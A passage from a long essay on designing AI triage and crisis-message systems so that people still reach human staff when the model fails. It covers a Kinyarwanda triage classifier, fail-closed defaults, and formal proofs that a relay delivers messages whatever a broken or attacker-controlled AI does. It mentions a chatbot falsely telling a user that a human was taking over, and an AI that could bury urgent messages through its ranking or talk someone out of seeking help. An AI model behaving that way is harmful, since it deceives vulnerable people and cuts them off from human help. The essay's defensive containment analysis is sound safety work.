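Neither law limits the share of suicidal users the software may miss, and California's annual count of referrals won't show how many it misses, just as Gaggle's count of alerts didn't. The state could ask companies to remove names from a random sample of conversations in which the chatbot made no referral, have clinicians read them, and report how many should have had one. The sample would need to include many emotional conversations, because suicidal messages are rare among requests for recipes and computer code.

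Neither law specifically prohibits a chatbot from falsely claiming that a human is taking over. Both require reminders, in some circumstances, that the user is talking to software, but those wouldn't have corrected the false promise to Shamblin, because he already knew he was talking to a chatbot and it told him a person was about to take over. A state could add one sentence forbidding a chatbot to claim that it has alerted a human, or transferred someone to one, unless it has.

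The laws also cover only some chatbots. California's covers those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which plausibly describes ChatGPT. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was designed for something else. Both exempt bots that companies use only for customer service, so an electricity company's bot wouldn't have to refer a customer to a crisis line if he writes that he can't pay his bill and doesn't want to live.

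## A medical triage tool that returns the patient to staff when the model fails

A patient in a clinic usually has a nurse nearby, unlike a person who asks a chatbot for help at home, so a clinic's triage tool can return the patient to staff when its model fails. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes software built to do this. Bayizere, an independent researcher in Kigali, set out to train a classifier to label patients' own descriptions of their symptoms in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, as critical, urgent or routine.

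The classifier isn't fit for use. All three versions that Bayizere trained failed the project's acceptance test, no clinician has checked the labels, and nobody has used the system with a patient. A program generated all 17,942 rows of the set used to measure accuracy from just nine sentences. The software around the model therefore has to work even when the model is missing or wrong.

### An error instead of a guess

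If the service has no model, the model can't classify a message, or the answer takes too long, the service returns an error with an instruction for staff to triage the patient by hand. It records no symptoms, urgency or queue entry.

An earlier version matched keywords when no model was available. In a test on Kinyarwanda messages, it caught a small minority of the critical cases and sent most to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere withdrew the exact rates because the script that produced them no longer exists, so readers can't check how badly it performed.

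Bayizere removed the keyword matcher, reasoning that a classifier that makes dangerous errors is worse than none because "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged." The project has no patients to test this on, but research on triage by nurses supports a weaker version of the claim. *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, which covers 493,211 Spanish cases, found that staff did reassess patients, but more often those in the most urgent categories. A very sick patient who is labelled low urgency is therefore less likely to be reassessed. In *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, South African staff told many stories of patients labelled green, the least urgent category, who died in the waiting area or after being sent home.

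A wrong label does less damage if a human reads the request anyway. Noora Health, a nonprofit, runs a WhatsApp service in India where nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's triage software. A language model extracts symptoms from each message, and fixed rules written by clinicians decide whether they indicate an emergency. A message that matches no emergency rule is labeled "non-emergency". The software missed 28 of 147 emergencies in a test, but nurses in the service still answer the messages and can flag emergencies it misses.

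One missed message came from a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted "severe hypertension", but the rule for it covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she wasn't. The software could use a third label, "no rule for this symptom", and show those messages to nurses early. This would have caught her message, but not one from a woman who wrote that her operation date had passed, because the model found no symptom in it.

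KinyaMed's error message has a similar gap, because it appears only if the software detects a failure. Bayizere once loaded a model without its tokenizer, the component that converts text into units the model can read. The model started normally, treated every word as unknown, and returned plausible probabilities unrelated to the message. In a clinic, the service would appear to be working. A startup check can catch this error by running a fixed sentence through the tokenizer and counting the unknown words.

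The model was also unstable. Changing the capitalization changed its answer for 31.5% of 200 test messages, and a single typo changed it for 21%. Bayizere proposes, but has not built, a check that would run each message twice, once with altered capitals and punctuation, and send the patient to staff if the answers differed. The check would roughly double the computing time, and it wouldn't catch a wrong answer that the model gave both times.

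### Which action the software refuses

Bayizere calls this design failing closed, because the software doesn't assign an urgency when it can't do so properly. It is also fail-open for the patient, because the request goes to a human.

| Action | What happens when the model fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the patient a label | The software refuses | Fail-closed |
| Passing the patient to staff | The software tells staff to triage by hand | Fail-open, if someone sees the error |
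| Adding the patient to the queue | The software refuses | Fail-closed |

A hospital's contract for a triage tool should therefore name the action that the software must refuse and the person who then takes over.

It is sensible not to assign a triage label when the model fails, but leaving the patient out of the queue is harder to defend, because the error message may then be the only sign that the patient is waiting. Bayizere's own queue rules suggest a better default. They place cases that the model declined, or answered with low confidence, below critical cases but above urgent ones, because the software has no information about them. This seems inconsistent with giving no queue entry to a message the model can't classify, though the queue rule may cover only cases where the model ran but gave no confident answer. The software could instead list every patient whose triage failed as "not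 triaged", in that same position and with their arrival time.

### An order that can wait and a patient who can't

Other designers want software to stop when it is unsure. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes "runtime assurance contracts" for AI agents in high-risk work. A contract lists the checks an agent must pass before it takes a consequential action. Each check returns a pass, a fail or "unknown", and a single fail or "unknown" blocks the action.

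The alternative is to add up the warning signs and block the action if the total is too high. Zabolotnii gives an example with three signs weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. No sign can reach the threshold alone, so an action with only one serious problem goes ahead. In simulated tests of a coding agent, this score let through 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. For yes-or-no signs, Zabolotnii proves that the score is as strict as separate checks only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

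The same arithmetic applies to referring a patient to staff. Convulsions should be enough to send someone to a nurse, however reassuring the rest of the message is. But strict rules still miss whatever their checks can't detect. In a second set of coding cases, written by an AI model that hadn't seen how the checks worked, the contract let through 16 of the 62 faults its checks were supposed to catch.

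Zabolotnii also describes an agent preparing a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it. A qualified clinician must then review the order, and the agent may never approve it itself. If no qualified clinician can review the order by the deadline, the agent must defer it or stop.

This default works for a repeat prescription of blood pressure tablets when the patient has a week's supply left, because a day's delay does no harm and the wrong drug could. It is wrong for a message from a woman who is bleeding heavily after giving birth, because an hour's delay could kill her, while a false alarm would take a few minutes of a nurse's time. Zabolotnii warns that a fail-closed policy can itself cause harm through delayed care and denied service, but the tests didn't measure that harm.

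The default should therefore depend on what happens if nobody acts for an hour. Some medication orders, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, can't wait either. One message may need both defaults. If an agent reads the bleeding woman's message and drafts a drug order, the software should pass her message on immediately but hold the order until a clinician approves it.

| What goes wrong | A request that can't wait | An action that can wait |
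|---|---|---|
| The model is missing or returns an error | Alert staff and list the patient as "not triaged" | Don't act, and try again |
| The model is too slow | Alert staff after a few seconds, and let a late answer raise the urgency but never lower it | Don't act, and keep waiting until a set deadline |
| The model has low confidence | Put the patient above urgent cases until a nurse decides | Ask a clinician to approve the action |
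| The model is confidently wrong | Neither default applies, so a human has to read the request anyway | Neither default applies, so independent checks have to catch the error |
| No human responds | Call a second person and tell the patient | Keep holding, and tell whoever needs the action |

New Orleans' tool for repeated crash calls already sends callers to a human whenever it doesn't get a clear "yes".

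### One nurse at night

Both defaults depend on someone being there to take over. In *Utilisation of the partogram among nurses and midwives in selected health facilities*, a survey of 131 labor-ward staff in Rwanda's Eastern Province, 45% said they worked alone on their shifts.

Suppose a heavily pregnant woman with a severe headache types her symptoms into a tablet in a clinic's waiting area at 3 a.m. The model times out, and an error appears on the screen at the front desk. The only nurse is delivering a baby next door and comes back 40 minutes later. If the error has disappeared by then, the queue is empty and the nurse has no reason to look for the woman.

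The old keyword matcher might have been better for her. It would probably have labeled her routine, but she would still have been next in an otherwise empty waiting room. Bayizere argues that a wrong label is worse than none, which assumes that staff notice when a label is missing. At night, an error that creates no queue entry could be more dangerous than a wrong label.

The clinic could fix most of this cheaply. The desk could sound an alarm until someone acknowledges the error, and phone a second person after two minutes. The tablet could tell the woman that no nurse has seen her message and that she should knock on the delivery room door. KinyaMed's normal messages already end by telling patients how to get help sooner, and none says that a condition can wait.

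A lost connection is harder to handle, because the server can't send an error to a clinic it can't reach. KinyaMed is meant for health centers with unreliable internet, but Bayizere acknowledges that it loses anything patients submit while disconnected. The staff's queue screen keeps showing the last list of patients it received, without showing how old the list is. The tablet itself should send the patient to the desk when it gets no reply, and the queue screen should show a warning once its list is more than a minute old.

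Held actions also need attention at night. A drug order that could wait at 9 p.m. may become urgent before the day shift arrives at 7 a.m. Each held order should have a deadline, after which the software treats it as urgent and calls someone.

### When many requests return to staff at once

Staff can also be present but overloaded. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed.

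More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled for at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 had been free and all the stalled cars had requested help at once, each operator would have had about 21 requests. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency crews waited on hold for 53 minutes. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to staff a line that lets crews reach a human within 30 seconds.

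A clinic could have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a hypothetical example, 15 patients arrive each hour, and a nurse needs five minutes to triage one by hand. If the model returns one patient in ten, the nurse spends about eight minutes an hour on triage. If the model stops working, each hour's arrivals need 75 minutes of triage. The queue then grows by three patients an hour, and after four hours a new arrival waits an hour for triage.

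Timeouts are also most likely when many patients write at once, which is when staff have the least time. KinyaMed would have needed about 26 times the computing capacity of the laptop that Bayizere tested to meet its target speed at the planned load. Low confidence can also send staff a surge of cases. The trained model's confidence never rose above 0.55 for the critical class, so under the project's review threshold it would have referred every case to a clinician.

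Waymo responded to the backlog partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively. If a clinic did something similar by letting the model decide at lower confidence when staff are busy, it would bring back the confident mistakes that Bayizere removed, at the worst time. Shortening the human check would be safer. The World Health Organization's triage manual for children, which Bayizere consulted, has staff look for emergency signs as soon as a child arrives, before registration. If a quick look took 30 seconds, a nurse could check all 15 patients in under eight minutes an hour and triage those without emergency signs more slowly.

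Engineers have a similar problem with backup software. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes a failure at Amazon in about 2001. The company's web servers got shipping times from a cache, a store of recent answers, and queried the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The extra queries locked up the database, which took down the entire website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide.

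AWS recommends using any essential backup as often as possible, because people rarely test one they almost never need. A clinic could have a nurse triage every tenth patient by hand without seeing the model's label. Staff would stay in practice, and comparing the nurse's label with the model's would help the clinic find critical patients the model had marked as routine.

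## A message relay that can be proved to deliver

When a triage model fails, a nurse can still sort patients by hand, but only if their messages reach her. The safest design saves each message for staff before any AI sees it. Designers can then prove mathematically that the AI can't make a message disappear, whatever it does.

Take an invented relay that could serve a clinic, a platform or a crisis line. It handles each message in four steps:

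1. The relay writes the message to a queue on disk that staff can see.
2. It sends the person a receipt. From then on, the message counts as accepted.
3. It gives the AI a copy. The AI may send back a label, such as "chest pain", and a rank, which is a number for how soon staff should open the message.
4. A staff member opens the original message. Only then does the relay take it off the queue.

Staff can open a message as soon as it is on the queue, without waiting for the AI. A message without a rank goes near the top, as an unclassified patient should in a triage tool.

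The pass-through property for this relay has two parts:

- **No loss:** an accepted message stays on the queue until a staff member opens it.
- **Time limit:** a staff member opens every accepted message within a stated number of minutes.

Computer scientists call the no-loss part a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A promise that staff will open each message "eventually" is a liveness property, meaning that something good happens at some point. Nobody can catch an operator breaking that promise, because staff might still open the message tomorrow. If the promise sets a limit of, say, 11 minutes, anyone who reads the log can see when the operator has broken it.

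### Proof by induction

The proof treats the relay as a set of steps that can happen in any order, any number of times. The claim is that, at every moment, each accepted message is on the queue or has been opened by staff.

When the relay first starts, all three sets are empty, so the claim holds. The rest of the proof is to check that no single step can make it false.

| Step | What changes | Why the claim still holds |
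|---|---|---|
| The relay saves a message | The message joins Q | Nothing leaves Q or O |
| The relay sends a receipt | The message joins A | The relay may do this only if the message is already in Q or O |
| The AI replies | A label and rank appear beside the message | A, Q and O stay the same |
| A staff member opens a message | The message moves from Q to O | It is still in one of them |
| The relay crashes and restarts | The relay's memory empties | All three sets are on disk |

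If the claim holds at the start and every step preserves it, then by induction it holds after any number of steps.

The row for the AI doesn't depend on what the AI returns, which could be "spam", a number with a million digits, or an instruction to delete the queue. The relay stores a label and rank if they are in the right format and otherwise ignores the reply. If the AI returns nothing, that step never happens, and the other rows don't depend on it. The proof therefore covers a model that is badly trained, broken or under an attacker's control, and the operator can replace the model without redoing the proof. This holds only if the AI has no other power over the queue, so engineers should run it under an account that can only read copies and write labels.

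The proof fails if the AI comes before the queue, as a spam filter does. Suppose the relay sends a receipt for every message but saves only the messages the AI approves. A rejected message is then in A but not in Q or O. A more accurate AI wouldn't repair the proof, because one wrong rejection breaks the claim. An engineer attempting the same proof for the VA's records system would have got stuck at the step where the software showed an order as complete but put it where hospital staff couldn't see it.

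Every feature that removes messages from the queue needs its own row. A cleanup job that deletes everything older than 30 days would break the claim unless it deleted only messages that staff had opened. A button that lets staff clear all the messages labeled "spam" at once would also break the claim, even though a human presses it, because the AI's label could cause a message to be deleted unread.

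### How ranking can still bury a message

The no-loss property allows a message to sit at the bottom of the queue for a very long time. How long depends on the number of staff, the number of messages and the rule for ordering them.

Suppose staff open 10 messages a minute whenever any are waiting. Messages arrive at up to 8 a minute, plus a burst of up to 60, so at most 60 + 8t arrive in any period of t minutes.

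If the queue was last empty t minutes ago, at most 60 + 8t messages have arrived since then, and staff have opened 10t. The number still waiting is therefore at most 60 + 8t − 10t, or 60 − 2t. So no more than 60 messages can ever be waiting, and the queue must empty within 30 minutes, when 60 − 2t reaches zero.

If the AI can rank messages freely, the worst wait is therefore 30 minutes. For example, 60 people write at once, and 8 more write every minute after that. The AI ranks one woman's message last and puts every newcomer above it. Over 30 minutes, staff open the other 59 messages from the burst, 240 from newcomers, and then hers. The relay hasn't lost any messages, but if she was having a stroke, she would have waited half an hour for staff to open hers.

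A five-minute rule shortens the woman's wait. Staff first open any message older than five minutes, in order of arrival, and the AI ranks only the rest. Once her message is five minutes old, staff will open it before any that arrived later. At most 60 messages are waiting, including hers, so staff reach it within another six minutes, which is at most 11 minutes after it arrived.

The exact worst case is 10 minutes, because by then staff have been busy for at least five minutes and have cut the queue to 50. An operator should promise 11 minutes to leave a small margin.

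The five-minute rule also copes much better when staff are slower than planned.

| Messages staff open per minute | Worst wait with free ranking | Limit with the five-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 9 | 60 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| 8 | No limit | 12.5 minutes |

With free ranking, the wait depends on how much faster staff open messages than new ones arrive, and that gap is small. If 8 messages arrive each minute and staff open only 8, the queue may never empty, and the AI can keep the woman's message at the bottom forever. With the five-minute rule, the wait depends mainly on how long staff take to open 60 messages.

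However, the five-minute rule can delay urgent messages. In the example, staff spend minutes 5 to 10 opening old messages. A man who reports just after minute 5 that his wife has stopped breathing waits almost five minutes, even if the AI correctly ranks his message first. With free ranking, staff would have opened it within seconds.

Staff could instead alternate between the oldest message and the highest-ranked one. They would then open five messages a minute in order of arrival and reach the woman's within 12 minutes. They would also open the man's within about 12 seconds, provided the AI ranked it first. Compared with the five-minute rule, her maximum wait would be one minute longer and his would be nearly five minutes shorter.

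### When too many messages keep coming

All these limits assume that staff can keep up on average. If 12 messages a minute arrive for hours and staff still open only 10, the backlog grows by 120 messages an hour under any ordering rule.

If the AI can rank messages freely, staff may never open the lowest-ranked one. When the AI ranks at least 10 of the 12 new messages that arrive each minute above it, staff always have something else to open.

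With the five-minute rule, staff eventually open every message, but the waits grow without limit. After about the first half hour, every message that staff open is more than five minutes old, so they are working in order of arrival. By t minutes into the overload, 12t messages have arrived. Staff need 1.2t minutes to open them all, so someone who writes at that point waits 0.2t minutes. That is 12 minutes for someone who writes an hour into the overload, and two hours for someone who writes ten hours in.

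| An hour into the overload | Free ranking | Five-minute rule | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a message that the AI ranks first | Seconds | 12 minutes | Seconds |
| Longest wait for a message that the AI ranks last | No limit | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |

Alternating is probably the best choice for a service that expects overloads, because the AI can still speed up an urgent message but can't hold one back forever. Its weakness is that people whose urgent messages the AI misjudges face the 24-minute wait. Operators should also set an alarm for when the oldest message has waited longer than the promised limit, because they then need more staff.

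### Proofs about networks with filters

An operator who wants to prove something about a real system needs to consider the other equipment that a message passes through. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (Panda, Lahav and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to check networks that contain middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls and caches. Middleboxes are harder to check than ordinary routers because what they do with a packet of data can depend on all the traffic they have already handled. They are also common, making up about a third of the devices in an earlier survey of 57 business networks.

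Panda and colleagues describe each middlebox in two parts. A short model specifies what the device does with each kind of packet, such as dropping malicious ones. What they call an oracle classifies each packet as malicious or not, and their tool treats that classification as an unknown. The tool then translates the network and a rule about it into logical formulas, and a solver searches for any combination of classifications, failures and timings that would break the rule. If the solver proves there is none, the rule holds however the filter classifies packets.

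This is the same idea as the AI's row in the relay's proof, except that a program does the checking. But if the rule itself mentions the verdict, as in "no malicious packet reaches this computer", the result still depends on the filter being right.

The tool also covers device failures, and each model specifies whether the device is fail-open or fail-closed. In one test, the researchers deleted rules from backup firewalls in a model of a data center with 1,000 computers. These mistakes have no effect until the main firewall fails. The tool found all of them and raised no false alarms. Such checks are needed. Panda and colleagues cite a study of real data centers in which misconfiguration made redundant equipment ineffective about 33% of the time. Optus's backup path for emergency calls also mostly failed when callers needed it.

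Some questions about these networks are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. Middleboxes have memory, so a network of them can imitate a general-purpose computer. Some questions about the network are therefore as hard as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. Panda and colleagues avoid this by allowing only simple models without loops and a narrow range of rules, mainly about which computers can receive which packets.

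Even permitted questions can take a long time to answer. Checking one rule on an internet provider's entire network, with 250 subnets, took about six minutes. The researchers proved that checking a small "slice" is enough for many networks, and doing so cut the median time to 0.21 seconds.

For an emergency line, the main limitation is that each rule must have the form "this computer never receives this packet." An engineer who wants to show that help is reachable can enter the rule "the helper never receives this message" and hope that the tool finds a counterexample. But a counterexample shows only that the message can arrive if events go a certain way, not that it always arrives.

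### Proofs about servers

IronFleet, a 2015 method for proving that programs on several computers work together correctly, can prove that something will eventually happen. Its developers used it to build a system that runs copies of the same program on several machines, so the service survives if some fail. They proved that a client that keeps sending a request to every copy eventually gets a reply. The proof assumes that enough copies keep running without running out of memory, and that the network eventually starts delivering messages between them promptly.

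The proof is a chain in which each condition leads to the next. For the relay, one link could be that if seven messages are ahead of the woman's, there will eventually be six. Each link needs three facts:

- The situation doesn't get worse while she waits.
- A particular action improves it.
- That action keeps happening.

Under the five-minute rule, all three facts are true once her message is five minutes old. No new message can overtake hers, opening the message at the front moves hers up by one, and staff keep opening messages. With free ranking, the AI can put a new message ahead of hers at any time, so the first fact is false and the proof fails.

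IronFleet's guarantee has no time limit, so a reply that took a year would satisfy it. The developers also spent about 3.7 person-years on the method and two systems, and wrote nearly eight lines of proof for every line of working code. But both systems worked the first time they ran, except for parts the proofs didn't cover.

A verified mail server is closer to the relay. Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying concurrent, crash-safe systems with Perennial*, built one called Mailboat and proved that messages it has delivered survive if the program crashes. Mailboat first writes an incoming message to a temporary folder. Once the whole message is there, it links the file into the user's mailbox in a single operation that either completes or has no effect. It then deletes the temporary copy. If the program crashes halfway through, the user never sees half a message, and the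 restarted server clears the temporary folder.

The relay should save messages in the same way and send the receipt only after the link is in place. If it crashes just before sending the receipt, the person may write again and staff may see the message twice, which is much better than missing it.

Mailboat's proof took less work than IronFleet's. One person verified the server in two weeks, although building the tools had taken two people five months. The server has 159 lines of code and 3,360 lines of proof. A relay that only saves, labels and orders messages could be about as small, so a national emergency service could easily afford to verify one.

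But the proof doesn't show that anyone ever receives their mail. An early version of Mailboat went into an endless loop when a user tried to read a message longer than 512 bytes, so the user would never have seen the message, even though it was safe on disk. Chajed and colleagues noticed this bug while working on the proof, even though the proof doesn't require loops to end. During the proof, they missed another bug that made the server open a file and never close it. A server that keeps doing this can eventually become unable to open new files, and so stop accepting mail.

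The proof also doesn't cover a crash of the whole machine, which could lose data the operating system hasn't yet written to disk. It doesn't cover the code that implements the standard email protocols either, and a bug there could lose a message before it reached the verified part.

Moon and Varshney (2026) proved in *Containment Verification* that a small framework for AI agents stays within its limits on reading files, using tools and taking steps, whatever the model outputs, as long as the output is in the expected format.

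### Reaching help whatever the AI does

The relay guarantees delivery only for messages it has accepted. A designer also needs to know whether a person can always get a message accepted, for instance when they have to go through a chatbot first.

The usual logics for checking software let a designer check whether every possible run of the system ends with a human opening the message, or whether at least one run does. The first check fails if the person is free not to ask for help, and the second passes even if delivery depends on the AI cooperating.

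Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic for a better question, which is whether some of the participants can bring about a result no matter what the others do. It treats the system as a game. At each step every participant chooses a move, and the moves together determine what happens next. The property that a help line needs looks like this:

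⟨⟨person, staff⟩⟩ ◇ opened

The double brackets contain the participants working together, and the diamond means "eventually". The formula means that the person and the staff have a strategy that leads to staff opening the message, whatever the AI does. The staff must be inside the brackets because otherwise they could defeat the strategy by never opening the message.

Alur and colleagues call this "adversarial possibility", as opposed to the "collaborative possibility" that an ordinary logic can express. Their example is a computer whose processors share memory. An earlier check of such a machine had shown only that a processor could always reach the memory if all the others cooperated. The new logic let engineers require that a processor be able to reach the memory however the others behaved.

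A program can check the formula by working backwards from the result. Suppose a chatbot transfers people to staff only when it classifies them as needing a transfer.

1. The program starts with the state in which staff have opened the message, and marks it as good.
2. It then marks any state from which the person and staff can force the system into a good state. The state "message on the queue" qualifies, because staff can open it.
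3. It repeats this until it can't mark any more states. The state "chatting" never qualifies, because if the person asks for a human, the AI can just keep chatting.

The formula is therefore false for someone who is chatting. If the designer adds a button that puts the message directly on the queue, the person can press it whatever the AI does, so "chatting" becomes a good state and the formula becomes true. The designer can also require the formula to hold in every state the system can reach, so a person can still get out after four hours of conversation.

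In the basic version of the logic, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. But models get large quickly, since a system with 30 on-off settings can have about a billion states.

A more serious problem is that the basic version assumes every participant can see the complete state of the system. In a model of Britain's silent-call filter, the formula would be true because pressing 55 when the recording asks always works for a caller who can use the keypad. But Kerry Power didn't know about 55 and couldn't hear the recording. Alur and colleagues show that checking the formula is undecidable in general when participants see only part of the state. Designers can avoid the problem by providing one action that works in every state, such as pressing a button that is always in the same place, so that the person doesn't have to know what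 the system is doing.

A matching condition on networks is much easier to check. Suppose the AI can drop or change anything that passes through it, every other device forwards messages correctly, and the sender can choose the route. Then the sender can force a message through if and only if some path to a helper avoids the AI. The sender can use such a path if one exists, and otherwise the AI can drop every message. An engineer can check this by deleting the AI from a map of the network and seeing whether the sender and the helper are still connected. The relay meets the condition because its AI only receives a copy of the message.

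Security engineers usually want the reverse, a network where no traffic can avoid inspection. In another test, Panda and colleagues required every packet to pass through an intrusion detector, then changed some routes so that packets would bypass the backup detector after the main one failed. Their tool found every bypass. An engineer on a help line could use the same check to look for messages that don't pass through the AI, but would want to find one.

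One path around the AI may not be enough, since other devices fail too. To deliver the message when any one other device has failed, the network needs two paths that avoid the AI and share no devices. The person must also be able to choose between them. Optus's customers often had another company's network in range, but their phones determined when to try it.

### The two generals problem

A person who sends a message may not know whether it arrived, and no proof can fully remove that doubt. This is an instance of the two generals problem, also called the coordinated attack problem.

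Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them. One general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation but needs to know it arrived, and so on.

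No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan worked, and take the version that needs the fewest messages. The enemy might capture the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't tell whether this has happened, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack too, even without the last message. So the last message was unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages possible. The only plan left uses no messages, and without communication neither general would attack.

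Halpern and Moses gave a more general explanation in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). To attack together, the generals need common knowledge of the attack, meaning that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that no group can gain common knowledge of anything by exchanging messages that might not arrive.

Helping someone is easier than coordinating the generals' attack, because a helper can usefully act alone. Staff who have read a message can send an ambulance without knowing whether the person saw the receipt. The relay should therefore never hold a message until the person confirms seeing the receipt, because a lost receipt would then block the request for help.

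The relay saves each message before sending a receipt, so a receipt proves that the message was saved. If no receipt arrives, the person can't tell whether the message was lost or only the receipt, so their phone should keep resending the message until one does. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failing, the first five would all fail only once in 100,000 times. But in a network outage they would probably all fail, so the phone should suggest another way to get help before the fifth attempt.

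The relay can number each message and merge copies so that staff don't see the same message five times. Merging removes messages from the queue, so the proof must cover this step. Merging is safe only if the copies have the same number and the same text. If someone writes "I feel dizzy" and then "I can't feel my arm", staff must receive both messages.

### Faults and floods

The proof is about a model of the relay, so it applies to the real relay only if the two match. The model assumes that a message on disk stays there, but disks fail. The relay could save each message on two machines in different buildings before it sends the receipt. A fire in one building then wouldn't destroy the only copy of a message, though the relay would take slightly longer to accept each one.

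Every published proof also relies on software that it doesn't check. Mailboat's proof depends on the compiler for the Go programming language and on a program that translates the server's code for the proof checker. IronFleet's depends on Windows. A bug in any of these could mean that the theorem doesn't hold for the real server.

A relay's connections to other systems may be its weakest part. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes software from its authors' company, MedFlow, that runs multi-step tasks in clinics. An early version ran 8,728 of these tasks at three sites and completed about 97%. The observed failures came from connections to outside systems. That version had no formal proofs, which are still being developed, but the planned proofs wouldn't have prevented these failures because they would assume that the outside systems work correctly.

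A flood of messages breaks a different assumption, that no more than 60 + 8t arrive in t minutes. The no-loss property would still hold, even after the disk filled and the relay had to refuse new messages, because it covers only accepted messages. A relay that refused every message would satisfy both properties.

The specification therefore needs a third rule requiring the relay to accept every message unless it is out of space or switched off. When it refuses one, it should immediately tell the person and give them a phone number. The operator should also publish the number of refusals, because figures about accepted messages leave them out.

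Even if staff opened the first message from each account before any repeats, an attacker with 6,000 accounts could give them ten hours of work. The operator could limit new accounts during an attack, but some new accounts would belong to people writing for the first time because they are in danger.

### People who never write and helpers who never act

If an AI persuades someone that their chest pain can wait, they never send a message, so the relay can't help them even though both of its properties still hold. The game in alternating-time logic doesn't capture this either. It treats the person's choice of move as free, so an AI in the game can't defeat a strategy by talking the person out of using it.

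The relay's design reduces this risk, because the AI receives a message only after the relay has saved it and never replies to the person. A general-purpose chatbot can't work this way, since no staff could read everything people type into it. The chatbot's operator can prove that the button works, but has to test what the chatbot says to people who might need to press it.

Staff can open a message without helping the person who sent it. OpenAI's support staff replied to Allan Brooks's descriptions of psychological harm with advice on personalization settings, and a log would have recorded each of his messages as opened. The 11-minute limit could make this worse. If five people have to open 10 messages a minute between them, each has 30 seconds per message, and staff who are falling behind could meet the limit by opening messages without reading them.

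The relay could keep each opened message on a second list until a staff member records what they did about it, and alert a supervisor if nobody has recorded anything within ten minutes. The same kind of proof would show that no message leaves that list early. A staff member could still type "done" after doing nothing, so a supervisor should call some of the people who wrote and ask whether they got help.
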